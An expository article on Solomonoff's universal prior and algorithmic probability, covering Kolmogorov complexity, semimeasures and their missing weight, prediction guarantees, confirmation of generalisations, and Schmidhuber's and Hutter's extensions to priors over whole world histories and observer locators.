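# The universal prior over descriptions of possible worlds, and the probability that a world has a given property

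## What a prior over descriptions of worlds is

A universal prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to possible worlds before any evidence, based on the length of their descriptions. Every world with a finite description gets some probability, and worlds with shorter descriptions get more. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, worked the idea out between 1960 and 1964. The underlying question in epistemology is how probable it is, before any evidence, that the world has a given property, such as a pattern that will continue or a region of space that nobody can ever observe. A further question is whether this probability can be derived from the descriptions of worlds alone.

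Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of how to revise beliefs, does not answer this question. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability (its prior) by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi point out in *Algorithmic probability* (2007), how probable a hypothesis makes the evidence is often easy to work out. Justifying a probability for the hypothesis before seeing any data is much harder.

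One long-standing proposal, called indifference, is to treat all possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour any of them. That works well enough for an urn that holds either all black balls or all white ones. But infinitely many possible worlds cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. Even for a finite list, the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are listed. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider 1,000 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. Indifference about the number of black draws gives 0, 500 and 1,000 the same probability. Indifference about the exact sequence of draws puts nearly all the probability on numbers close to 500, because more than 10^299 sequences contain exactly 500 black draws and only one contains none. Indifference about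 sequences also rules out learning, because black and white are still equally probable for the last draw after 999 black draws in a row.

### Programs as descriptions

A description is a finite string that completely specifies an object. Rathmanner and Hutter's example, "One thousand 9s in a row", specifies a thousand-digit number in about 25 characters. "A random thousand-digit number" is nearly as short, at 30 characters, but it fits an enormous range of numbers, so it doesn't completely specify any of them. For a typical number of that size, the shortest complete description is roughly the number written out.

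English is too loose for exact lengths, so the theory uses computer programs. A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is an idealised computer in which a head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Most such machines do one job. A universal machine can do the job of any other: for each Turing machine there is a fixed translating prefix, and the universal machine, fed that prefix and then the other machine's program, prints what the other machine would have printed. Whatever any machine can describe, a universal machine can therefore describe too, for a constant number of extra bits. (There are infinitely many universal machines, and an object may have a much shorter program on one than on another.)

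The complexity of an object x, which most of the literature calls its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of its shortest program on the chosen universal machine U. Writing ℓ(p) for the length of a program p:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Few strings have low complexity. There are 2^1000 binary strings of exactly 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 programs of under 990 bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one in a thousand of the 1,000-bit strings can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

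### Weights that add up

The obvious way to favour short descriptions is to halve the weight for every extra bit, so that a description of n bits weighs 2^−n. But the total weight of all binary strings is then infinite, because there are 2^n strings of length n and the strings of each length together weigh 1. Solomonoff ran into this problem in his first report. As Gács and Vitányi recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (2011), he made the sum finite by multiplying the weight of each string of length k by (1 − ε)^k, where ε is a small positive number. The theory does not determine the value of ε.

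A cleaner repair limits which strings count as descriptions. A set of strings is prefix-free if no string in it is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 is prefix-free, and adding 11 would spoil it, because 110 and 111 both begin with 11. Suppose that a machine reads its input bit by bit, with no marker for the end. It has to stop reading as soon as it has a complete program, so no complete program can be the beginning of a longer one. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of the descriptions d in a prefix-free set never add up to more than 1:

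Σ 2^(−ℓ(d)) ≤ 1

For a quick proof, suppose fair coin flips supply the input one bit at a time. The flips match a given description d with probability 2^(−ℓ(d)), because each of its ℓ(d) bits matches with probability one half. No run of flips can begin with two different descriptions, since one of the two would then be the beginning of the other. The flips can therefore match at most one description, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. On a universal machine the total is less than 1, as Hutter and colleagues note, because some runs of flips start computations that never finish. No general method can identify all of these runs in advance.

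### The probability of a property

A property is a condition that each described object meets or fails. Let W(A) be the summed weight of all the descriptions whose objects have property A, and let W be the summed weight of all the descriptions there are. The probability of the property is then

P(A) = W(A) / W

The division makes up for any shortfall in the total. (Rescaling has theoretical costs of its own, Hutter and colleagues warn, and much of the mathematics leaves the weights as they are.)

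An object's weight is the sum of the weights of all its descriptions. The shortest contributes the most, since a program n bits longer contributes only 2^−n as much. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the total weight of a string x exceeds 2^(−K(x)), the weight of its shortest description, by at most a constant factor that is the same for every x. So for a single string, it hardly matters whether one counts all the descriptions or only the shortest.

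The probability of a property can depend heavily on which objects one adds up, because it may come from many long descriptions that each have little weight. For example, a program can consist of a c-bit instruction, "print the next thousand bits", followed by the bits themselves. Such a program has weight 2^−(1000+c). There are 2^1000 of these programs, and more than 999 in a thousand of them print patternless strings, meaning strings that no program can shorten by more than ten bits. Together those programs have a weight of nearly 2^−c. A thousand-bit string is therefore fairly likely to be patternless, even though each patternless string is extremely improbable.

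A toy language with four descriptions illustrates the formula. It is far too small to be a universal machine's language, but its weights add up to 1, so dividing by their sum leaves them unchanged. An observation sequence is the string of symbols that represents everything an observer perceives, in order.

| Description | Weight | Observation sequence | Second region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 000000… | no |
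| 10 | 1/4 | 010101… | no |
| 110 | 1/8 | 000111… (ones from then on) | no |
| 111 | 1/8 | 000000… | yes |

Descriptions 0 and 111 both yield endless zeros, but the world of 111 also has a second region, which no observation ever reaches. "The fourth symbol is 0" holds only for these two descriptions, so its prior probability is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. "There is a second region" holds only for 111, so its prior probability is 1/8.

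Evidence removes the descriptions that conflict with it, and the survivors keep their relative weights. If E is the evidence,

P(A given E) = W(A and E) / W(E)

and the total W has dropped out, so any shortfall in it no longer matters. Suppose that the observer has seen 000. Description 10 is out, because its second symbol is 1, and the other three weigh 3/4 between them. The probability that the fourth symbol is 0 rises from 5/8 to 5/8 ÷ 3/4, or 5/6. The probability of a second region rises too, from 1/8 to 1/6, although nobody has seen anything of such a region; it goes up only because a rival has gone. A fourth zero would eliminate 110 as well and bring it to 1/5. There it would stay for good, since 0 and 111 agree on every symbol that could ever arrive and their weights remain at four to one.

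### Why the weight halves with each bit

Any prior over an infinite list of descriptions must favour short ones to some degree. Only finitely many descriptions have any given length, and the total probability is finite, so the combined probability of all descriptions longer than n bits must approach zero as n grows. This doesn't determine how fast the weights fall with length. Weights that fell by two thirds with each extra bit would also have a finite sum and favour short descriptions.

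Rathmanner and Hutter derive the halving by applying indifference to programs instead of worlds. In the toy language, the longest description has three bits, so we treat all eight three-bit strings as equally probable. Four of them begin with 0. A machine that reads description 0 stops after one bit and ignores the other two, so all four strings yield the same world, which gets 4/8. Two strings begin with 10, which gives the alternating world 2/8, and the strings 110 and 111 get 1/8 each. These are the weights in the table. Shorter descriptions are more probable because they leave more bits free. In general, a program p of length ℓ(p) has 2^(L−ℓ(p)) extensions to any greater length L, and each extension has probability 2^−L, so the program gets 2^(−ℓ(p)) whatever L is.

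The result reconciles two maxims that seem to conflict. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and a universal prior gives every describable explanation an initial probability above zero. Occam's razor favors the simplest explanation, which the prior makes the most probable at the start. But the prior depends on a choice of language, so the argument doesn't justify Rathmanner and Hutter's description of it as "completely objective". The argument replaces indifference among worlds with indifference among the input strings of a particular language, and somebody has to choose that language. For example, a code that used two bits for each of the four toy worlds would make them equally probable. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves count the choice of a reference machine among the field's outstanding problems. The derivation shows only that anyone who accepts a language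 of this kind, and has no preference among its input strings, is committed to the halving.

### How Solomonoff reached the idea

Solomonoff studied at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to found probability on logic. According to Solomonoff's *Notes on Scientific Method*, Carnap represented each possible universe by a long string of symbols and gave every string a probability, so that prediction meant comparing the probabilities of different continuations. Carnap's first probability function could detect only the kind of regularity found in a sequence like repeated coin tosses, and Solomonoff wanted one that could handle any regularity anyone could describe. Claude Shannon's theory of information, published in 1948, suggested an approach. If probable data take few bits to store, then a general method for compressing data would give probabilities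 when run in reverse. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, quotes her late husband on the obstacle, which was that any data can fit into a single bit under a suitable definition. Turing machines, which he learned about from Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy in the 1950s, gave him a general language for descriptions, and Noam Chomsky's formal grammars, which he recast in probabilistic form, helped him connect language to probability. His report of February 1960 assigned 2^−n to a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits, and then proposed giving some weight to the longer descriptions as well. He published a fuller version in two papers in 1964. The abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* says "Few rigorous results are presented", which may help explain why the work received little attention. The Russian mathematician Andrey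 Kolmogorov, who was interested in information and randomness, arrived at the same measure of complexity independently and published it in 1965. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin write in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (2023) that hardly anybody had noticed Solomonoff's work until Kolmogorov began to cite it.

### What the formula leaves open

Solomonoff intended his weighting for one use, predicting how a sequence continues. Others have used the same kind of weighting for other purposes, and they reach different probabilities because the formula leaves three choices open. The first is what counts as a description. It can be a program for some machine, in which case they must also choose the machine and whether programs must halt, or it can be a sentence of a formal language. The second is what the descriptions describe, which might be a stream of observations, a whole world, the state of an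 observer, or which sentences are true and which are false. The third is which properties get a probability.

In the toy language, these decisions depend on one another. If the objects are observation sequences, 0 and 111 both describe the endless run of zeros, which has a weight of 5/8. If the objects are worlds, 0 and 111 describe two different worlds, and the simpler one is four times as probable as the other. The probability that the fourth symbol is 0 is 5/8 either way. But "There is a second region" has a probability of 1/8 if the objects are worlds and an undefined probability if they are sequences, because the statement is neither true nor false of a run of zeros.

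## Probabilities for properties of what is observed

Solomonoff chose to describe only observation sequences, so only properties of the observations can have a probability. Leonid Levin gave the idea a rigorous form around 1970, and most of the later mathematics builds on his version. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the restriction to observations on practical grounds, arguing that people reason inductively to make decisions and that decisions depend only on predictions of future observations. Tomorrow's weather, next month's share prices and the colour of the next raven are all continuations of a sequence of past observations.

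### A machine fed by coin flips

The definition of complexity in the previous section used programs that print one object and stop. An endless observation sequence needs a machine that can keep printing. A monotone machine reads its input one bit at a time and writes its output one symbol at a time, and it can never take back a symbol. Suppose that fair coin flips supply the input of a universal machine of this kind. Then M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x:

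M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p for x

A program is minimal for x if the machine, after reading all of it, prints something that begins with x, and no shorter beginning of the program would have been enough. In the toy language of the previous section, M(000) is 3/4, the combined weight of the three descriptions whose sequences begin with 000. To predict the next symbol after x, one divides:

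M(1 given x) = M(x1) / M(x)

If a program of k bits prints a sequence forever, M never falls below 2^−k on that sequence. On a patternless sequence, M roughly halves with every symbol. Levin's result that the shortest program accounts for a fixed share of a string's total weight applies to programs that print the string and stop, but not to M. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, cite a 1983 proof by Peter Gács that no constant factor bounds the gap between M and the shortest program's weight for all strings.

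The universal prior needs no special treatment for chance. The input bits are fair coin flips, so an instruction to copy the rest of the input to the output, without end, makes the output a sequence of fair coin flips too. Other instructions turn fair flips into tosses of a biased coin, or add noise to a regular pattern. The same sum therefore includes both deterministic and probabilistic laws.

### The same prior as a mixture of hypotheses

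There is a second way to build M, which starts from probabilistic hypotheses instead of programs. A hypothesis ν assigns a probability ν(x) to every string x, namely the probability that the observations begin with x. For an ordinary probability measure, ν(x0) and ν(x1) add up to ν(x). A semimeasure may fall short:

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1)

The hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, meaning those whose values some program can approximate from below, with no guarantee of how close the approximation is at any point. M is one of them, because we can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding each program's weight to a total as soon as its output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x), but a program that has printed nothing so far may still contribute later.

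The two constructions meet because a universal machine works by imitation. Once the coin flips have supplied the translating prefix for some machine T, the flips that follow feed T. T's own output begins with x with some probability ν(x), and ν is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Every semimeasure of this kind comes from some machine. Adding up over all the prefixes gives

M(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

where the weight w(ν) is the probability of the prefix. Levin had shown that M and such mixtures agree up to constant factors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two recipes produce exactly the same set of priors, if one leaves aside the value for the empty string. Choosing a universal machine and choosing the weights of the hypotheses are thus the same choice.

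Since every term in the sum is positive, M is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x) for every string x

If a hypothesis ν in the mixture M gives the observations some probability, M gives them at least w(ν) times that probability, where w(ν) is the fixed weight of ν. This property is called domination, and most of the theory's results rest on it. By convention, w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν.

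The mixture includes defective measures, although a mixture of proper probability measures alone would look more natural. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can tell which programs compute proper measures. Approximating the mixture requires listing its members, and the only workable list includes the defective ones.

### Three grades of property

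The easiest properties to handle depend on a fixed number of symbols. For example, the probability that the fourth symbol is 0 is the sum of M(x) over the eight four-symbol strings x that end in 0.

Other properties become certain at some finite time if they hold, but nobody can say in advance when. "A 1 appears sooner or later" is an example. The first 1 may come at any position, so the probability is

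M(1) + M(01) + M(001) + M(0001) + …

No sequence can begin with two of these strings, so the sum counts no sequence twice. Like M, the sum is lower semicomputable. No observation can refute the property, because the first 1 may still appear after any finite number of zeros.

No finite run of observations can establish or refute a property such as "there are infinitely many ones". Under an ordinary probability measure, the probabilities of the finite beginnings still determine a unique probability for this property, as they do for every property that can be built from finite beginnings in countably many steps. But M isn't an ordinary measure, and its defect starts to matter for properties like this one.

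### The missing weight

Some programs print x and then nothing more, for example because they loop for ever without reaching another print instruction. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x) by their total weight.

This happens after every string. Wood and colleagues put a floor under the loss. Take any program whose output begins with x, and put in front of it the instruction "run what follows, but stop after n symbols", where n is the length of x. The instruction costs K(n) bits and a constant. So for every program that gets as far as x, there is a slightly longer one that stops there, and the share of M(x) that disappears is at least

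c × 2^(−K(n))

for some positive constant c. The loss is uneven, because a length such as 2^1000 has a short description and most lengths near it do not. (Wood and colleagues use the floor to show that domination doesn't require a mixture. They construct a dominating prior that gives each value of the first symbol exactly one half. It loses nothing at that step, which no mixture can manage.) The losses along any one sequence add up to at most 1, so they must shrink towards zero.

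A small change to the toy language shows the consequence. Suppose that description 111 now prints two zeros and then falls silent.

| Description | Weight | Output | Infinitely many ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 000000… | no |
| 10 | 1/4 | 010101… | yes |
| 110 | 1/8 | 000111… (ones from then on) | yes |
| 111 | 1/8 | 00, then nothing | unclear |

M(00) is 3/4, but M(000) is 5/8 and M(001) is 0, so their sum is 1/8 less than M(00). As a result, even "no 1 ever appears" has two candidate probabilities. The first is the limit of M(0), M(00), M(000) and so on, which is 1/2 and counts only the programs that print zeros for ever. The second is 1 minus the probability that a 1 appears, or 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, which also counts the silent program.

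Wyeth and Hutter make the ambiguity precise by proving that any semimeasure that starts at 1 corresponds to exactly one probability measure over finite and infinite sequences, which gives each finite sequence x the weight lost at x. The total weight is then 1, but some of it is on sequences that end. To extend the semimeasure to a property of infinite sequences, they count a finite sequence in the property's favour only if all its infinite continuations have the property. The silent output 00 therefore counts neither for "infinitely many ones", which gets 3/8, nor for "finitely many ones", which gets 1/2, so the two add up to 7/8.

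The remaining 1/8 can be interpreted in different ways. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2016 that it is the probability that the observer dies, after which no observations arrive. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise attributes it to the possibility that interaction ends at a finite time. On this reading, the last row of the table describes a short life in which the observer sees no ones, so "finitely many ones" is true of it.

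Wyeth and Hutter instead interpret the missing weight as ignorance. The silent program makes no prediction about what follows 00, so the 1/8 could belong to any continuation. M then represents a set of probability measures, called a credal set, with one measure for each way of distributing the missing weight. A property therefore has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For "infinitely many ones" the range runs from 3/8, if none of the missing weight goes to such sequences, to 1/2, if all of it does.

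A third option is to repair the prior so that nothing goes missing. Solomonoff's normalisation does this one symbol at a time. It looks only at the programs that print a next symbol, and rescales their weights so that the predictions add up to 1:

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) × M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

where a is either symbol. One could also throw out every program that ever falls silent, and rescale what is left once and for all. These sound like the same repair, but they give different answers.

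| Treatment of the missing 1/8 | Infinitely many ones | Finitely many ones |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence ends | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| Ignorance | 3/8 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 5/8 |
| Solomonoff's normalisation | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Discard all silent programs | 3/7 | 4/7 |

The normalisations differ because Solomonoff's gives the silent program's weight only to programs 0 and 110, which produce the same output as the silent program until it stops. Discarding the silent program from the outset also increases the weight of program 10, whose output differs from the silent program's at the second symbol.

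Normalising makes the probabilities of a property and its negation add up to 1. It also preserves domination, since Leike and Hutter prove that M_norm(x) is never smaller than M(x). However, M_norm is no longer lower semicomputable. It is a ratio of two quantities that both rise as one approximates them, so the estimate can move down as well as up. Wyeth and Hutter also see no canonical way to redistribute the weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that anyone who accepts this weaker kind of computability might as well start from a mixture of all the measures that are computable in this sense.

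Of these readings, treating the missing weight as a chance of death seems the hardest to defend. The silent programs are in the mixture because nobody can filter them out, a reason unrelated to how long observers live. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing weight tends to match a real chance of death. Sterkenburg objects that the theory claims to be general because anything can be encoded as a sequence of symbols, so the end of the observations should be encodable too. A special symbol for "nothing further" would encode it. Reading the weight as ignorance avoids this problem, although it leaves many properties without an exact probability.

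### What the theory guarantees

Even with the gap, M has strong guarantees as a predictor. If a k-bit program prints the observation sequence, M gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability of one half or less at most k times, however long the sequence continues. This is because the value of M starts at 1, at least halves each time this happens, and never falls below 2^−k on this sequence.

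Solomonoff published the corresponding result for chancy sources in 1978. Suppose that a computable probability measure μ generates the observations. An informed predictor, who knows μ, gives the next symbol its true probability. Compare this with M's prediction at each step, square the difference and add up the squares over the whole infinite future. The expected total is finite:

Σ E[(M(1 given the past) − μ(1 given the past))²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w(μ))

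With w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), the right-hand side is about 0.35 × K(μ).

The proof starts from domination, which means that the ratio μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds 1/w(μ), so the expected logarithm of the ratio is at most ln(1/w(μ)) for strings of any length. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each symbol, because the probability of a string is the product of its successive predictions. Pinsker's inequality implies that the expected value of each term is at least twice the squared difference between the two predictions. The expected sum of the squared differences is therefore at most ½ ln(1/w(μ)).

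If the source has a weight of 2^−1000, the total squared error is at most about 347. A prediction that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such misses is below 35,000 over all time. With probability 1, the errors shrink to zero. But the bound doesn't restrict when the misses occur, and they might last for an ordinary observer's whole life. Other measures of success give similar results. Leike and Hutter cite a bound on the number of wrong guesses, by which a predictor using M makes E + O(√E) wrong guesses where the informed predictor makes E, so the excess is a vanishing share of E when E is large.

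All of this assumes a computable source. A different guarantee, which Sterkenburg sets out, makes no assumption about where the observations come from. It measures a predictor's loss on each symbol as −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to that symbol. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a prediction of one half costs one bit, and a confident wrong prediction costs a great deal. The regret of M relative to a rival predictor is M's total loss minus the rival's. For every rival ν in the mixture and every finite sequence x,

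regret = log₂(ν(x) / M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w(ν))

The equality holds because the losses on the individual symbols add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole string, and the inequality follows from domination. If a weather forecaster's method has a weight of 2^−20 in the mixture, M's total loss never exceeds the method's by more than 20 bits, however many days they predict, even if the weather follows no computable law.

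The limit is relative to other methods, so M still does badly on a sequence that no method can predict. M can also keep making occasional errors forever, as long as its rival's losses grow enough to keep M within the limit. Sterkenburg points out that M's predictions do not always converge to the truth on a sequence where those of some predictor in the mixture do. For any two priors of this type, there are sequences on which their predictions never settle into agreement. The convergence theorem allows such sequences, but only with probability zero under every computable source.

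Both proofs use only one property of M, domination. They would work with any positive weights, even weights that favoured long programs over somewhat shorter ones, although the constants would change. So, as Sterkenburg argues, the guarantees give little support to Occam's razor. They depend on the prior leaving no hypothesis out, and they favour simple hypotheses only in that a larger weight means a smaller bound.

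### How a generalisation gains support

A prior can predict well and still give a general law probability zero, whatever the evidence. Suppose each ball drawn from an endless supply is black with some fixed but unknown probability, and the prior over that probability is uniform from 0 to 1. After n black balls in a row, the next is black with probability (n+1)/(n+2), which approaches 1 as n grows. But the probability that the next m balls are all black is (n+1)/(n+m+1), which goes to zero as m grows. The hypothesis that all the balls are black starts with probability zero, because a uniform prior gives any single value probability zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Carnap's inductive logic had the same defect.

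Rathmanner and Hutter count it as an advantage of M that it avoids this zero. A short program prints "black" for ever, and if it is c bits long, the generalisation that all the balls are black starts with a probability of at least 2^−c. After n black balls, the surviving programs are those whose output begins with at least n blacks. As n grows, this set shrinks towards the programs that never print anything else, so their share of the surviving weight rises towards 1 and the generalisation is confirmed. One could get the same effect in the urn by assigning "all black" a positive probability by hand, but M does this in advance for every regularity that a program can express.

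Certainty that every ball is black comes very slowly, however. A rival program that prints "black" up to some position N and "white" from then on needs only about K(N) bits more than the program for endless black. After a million black balls, the colour could still switch at position 10^1000 or 10^(10^1000), and both numbers have short descriptions. Leike and Hutter show that the remaining doubt after t observations is at least a constant times 2^(−m(t)), where m(t) is the lowest complexity of any number from t upwards. This doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that decreases to zero. Predictions of the next ball improve much sooner, because a program that switches colour at the next ball has to specify that position, and most positions have no short description.

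An observation that fits a hypothesis can lower its probability. Leike and Hutter consider four kinds of observation: black ravens, non-black ravens, black non-ravens, and non-black non-ravens. By a principle of the philosopher Jean Nicod, each black raven should raise the probability of the hypothesis "all ravens are black". Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior for which the first black raven lowers it. The prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an endless run of non-black non-ravens, 1/4 to an endless run of black ravens, and slightly less than 1/4 to one black raven followed by non-black ravens for ever. The small remainder goes to a copy of M, which keeps the prior universal. The hypothesis starts with a probability of at least 75%. The first black raven rules out the sequence without ravens, which had contributed most to that probability. If the remainder is 1%, the probability drops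 to 53% at most.

That prior is contrived, but drops also occur on every universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that on any computable sequence without non-black ravens, M's probability for the hypothesis falls infinitely often on its way to 1. The drops occur because of the missing weight. Leike and Hutter count a program that stops printing as compatible with the hypothesis, since it never prints a non-black raven. The next symbol refutes every program that has just stopped, so the hypothesis loses their weight. At some steps this loss is larger than the gain from refuting programs that contradict the hypothesis. Solomonoff's normalisation leaves no weight on programs that stop printing, and on a computable sequence the drops then end after finitely many steps. They would also end if only endless sequences counted as support, because programs that stop printing would then count against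 the hypothesis. The endless series of drops therefore depends on how one interprets the missing weight and has little to do with ravens.

For the occasional drop, however, Leike and Hutter blame Nicod's principle. They repeat an example by the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, where the generalisation is false. Any Bayesian who is initially undecided between these two worlds should therefore lose confidence in the generalisation after randomly picking a black raven, whichever prior they use for everything else.

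### Short statements of improbable properties

The probability of a property is the total weight of the programs whose output has it. The length of the sentence that expresses the property does not enter into the calculation, so "All ravens are black" does not get a high prior probability just because it is short.

The length of a statement does not determine its probability. "The first twenty symbols are all 0" and "at least one of the first twenty symbols is 0" are about equally long, but every sequence with the first property has the second, and most sequences with the second lack the first. Adding "not" hardly lengthens a statement but turns a probability of 0.001 into one of about 0.999. A long statement can also be almost certain. For example, the property of not beginning with a particular patternless string of a thousand bits cannot be stated without spelling out those bits, yet it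 holds for all programs except a set with a minute total weight.

A short statement can also describe a very improbable property. Consider the property that the first million symbols are the earliest string of that length, in dictionary order, that no program shorter than a million bits can print. Such a string must exist, because there are fewer short programs than strings. Although the statement is short, any program that prints the string needs about a million bits, so M gives the property a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000). The statement doesn't provide a way to produce the string, because finding it would require knowing what every shorter program eventually prints, and no program can work that out.

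The length of a statement does matter when the statement amounts to instructions. "The symbols alternate, starting with 0" translates directly into a program, so the property has at least that program's weight. A short statement of this kind therefore guarantees a minimum probability, but it sets no maximum. Length and probability are also loosely connected under any prior. As with descriptions, nearly all the hypotheses in an infinite list of incompatible ones must have long statements and very low probabilities, but this doesn't determine which of the long ones have higher probabilities.

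## Probabilities for whole worlds and the observer's place in them

Solomonoff's prior gives no probability to statements about regions of space that nobody ever observes. Such statements have probabilities only if the descriptions cover whole worlds. Schmidhuber (1997) proposed such a prior in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*. He assumed that a universe evolves in discrete steps and that a finite string describes its state at each step. The universe's entire history is then one string, finite or infinite, which some program prints. The prior probability of a history is the probability that a universal machine prints it when running a program made of random symbols.

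Schmidhuber used this prior to ask whether a short program runs our universe. Many programs print a history that begins as ours has. Most of them are long, but the shortest ones account for most of the weight, so he concluded that our program is probably short and that the future will probably stay regular. This is Solomonoff's argument, with the history of the world in place of the observation sequence. The substitution creates a problem that Solomonoff didn't have, because people see only a minute part of the history from the inside, rather than reading it from the first symbol, and they don't know where in the string that part is.

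### Marking the worlds that contain an observer

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, from 2000, treats the problem in a brief example. Let h be a function that marks histories: h(y) = 1 if a particular observer, such as the reader, inhabits the universe with history y, and h(y) = 0 otherwise. The observer's evidence is simply that h has the value 1. For a marked history x, Bayes' rule gives

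P(x given h = 1) = P(x) / Σ P(z), summed over all histories z with h(z) = 1

If two histories both contain the observer, one that takes 1,000 bits to describe is 2^50 times as probable as one that takes 1,050. A property's probability is the share of the marked weight that belongs to histories with that property, as in the toy language of the first section.

The formula works for any prior over histories. Schmidhuber considered several, including some based on machines more powerful than Turing machines and one that penalises slow computation. Under all of them, he argues, a particular history is very improbable if it includes truly random events, since its description must include the outcome of each one. Such histories can still have considerable combined weight, as patternless strings do, so this doesn't make randomness itself improbable.

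### What the marking function would have to recognise

The example leaves h undefined. To use the formula, someone would have to specify whether each describable history contains the observer. But a history is a raw string of symbols, with no labels for brains, bodies or even objects.

If the criterion is too lax, h marks too many histories. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, considers a program that writes the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). The output contains every finite string, so it also contains a complete record of any observer's life, in any code. If containing the record were enough, h would mark this history. Suppose that the counting program takes 50 bits and the laws of our universe take 1,000. The list of numbers would then be 2^950 times as probable as our universe, so everyone should be practically certain of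 living in a list of numbers.

A strict criterion excludes too much. If h required the record to appear as one unbroken stretch of the string, it would exclude our own universe, because in a history that lists the state of every point in space at each moment, the symbols for a single brain are scattered among the symbols for everything else.

A usable criterion has to lie between the two, and it has to settle when a physical process amounts to an observer. Schmidhuber thought that the answer depends on who is asking, because one observer may see life where another sees noise. He suggested that observers recognise life by its similarity to their own, meaning that a fairly short program converts a record of one into a record of the other. *The Observer Class Hypothesis* (2011) also uses similarity, and puts all people's mental states in one class because a person's neural patterns resemble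 one another from moment to moment and different people's patterns are similar enough for them to converse. But similarity comes in degrees, and h has only two values. It must also distinguish the particular observer in the formula from anyone very similar.

Even a perfectly clear criterion could be impossible to apply to an infinite history. A long enough search will find the observer's place in the history if there is one, but no finite search can establish that there is none.

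There is also no choice of h that specifies where in a history the observer is. The function indicates only whether the observer is somewhere in the history, so a history with a billion copies of the observer gets the same value as a history with one. Hutter credits Schmidhuber with the idea of sampling universes consistent with our existence but calls his treatment of observers informal. In Hutter's view, a theory has to specify both the universe and the observer's place in it.

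### A program for every world

Hutter argues that the shortest theories are worthless if they leave out the observer's place. A single short program can run every computable world, a few steps of each at a time, just as one approximates M by running all programs in parallel. Schmidhuber noticed that running all histories takes much less information than running one typical history, because most histories have no short description and a program that runs them all doesn't have to specify any one of them.

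This program contains our world and is shorter than any theory in physics, but it predicts nothing. The best theory therefore can't just be the shortest one that contains our world. Suppose a program runs all four toy worlds side by side. An observer who has seen 000 exists in three of them. The next digit is 0 in two of those and 1 in the third, so the program is compatible with either. When a program runs every computable world, every computable future follows any given past in at least one world.

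The all-worlds program becomes useful once we add a locator, the part of a description that picks out an observer's data within the described world. The locator must first specify which world is ours by giving the program q for it. A physicist who adopted the all-worlds theory would therefore still have to discover the laws of our universe, and the complete description would be slightly longer than the laws alone. The probabilities would not change, because each world's weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) is multiplied by the same constant for the all-worlds program.

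The counting program does worse. Hutter imagines a snapshot of our entire universe, written as a binary number u. The snapshot is at position u in the list, so although the laws are trivial, the locator has to spell out u and is as long as the data.

Hutter thinks a single universe could have this defect too. The list of numbers could equally well be one enormous universe in which everything happens somewhere, and a perfect map of it would be useless to anyone who didn't know their position on it. He sees the same trade-off in the history of astronomy. Each move to a larger world, from one centred on the Earth to one centred on the Sun and then to billions of galaxies, left people less able to explain why they are here and not elsewhere. Better predictions far outweighed this loss until the proposed worlds became so large that they contained everything.

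### Adding a locator

Hutter's remedy is to judge a theory by its total length. A complete theory of everything, in his terms, is a pair of programs. Program q generates the history of the world, and program s reads that history and extracts one observer's observation sequence from it. Among all the pairs whose output agrees with what the observer has seen so far, we should choose the one with the smallest

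ℓ(q) + ℓ(s)

and then let it run on to predict the rest. This removes the need for a function like h. The program s only has to extract the right string from one world, and nobody needs a general test for observers. To check a pair, one compares its output with the actual observations, symbol by symbol.

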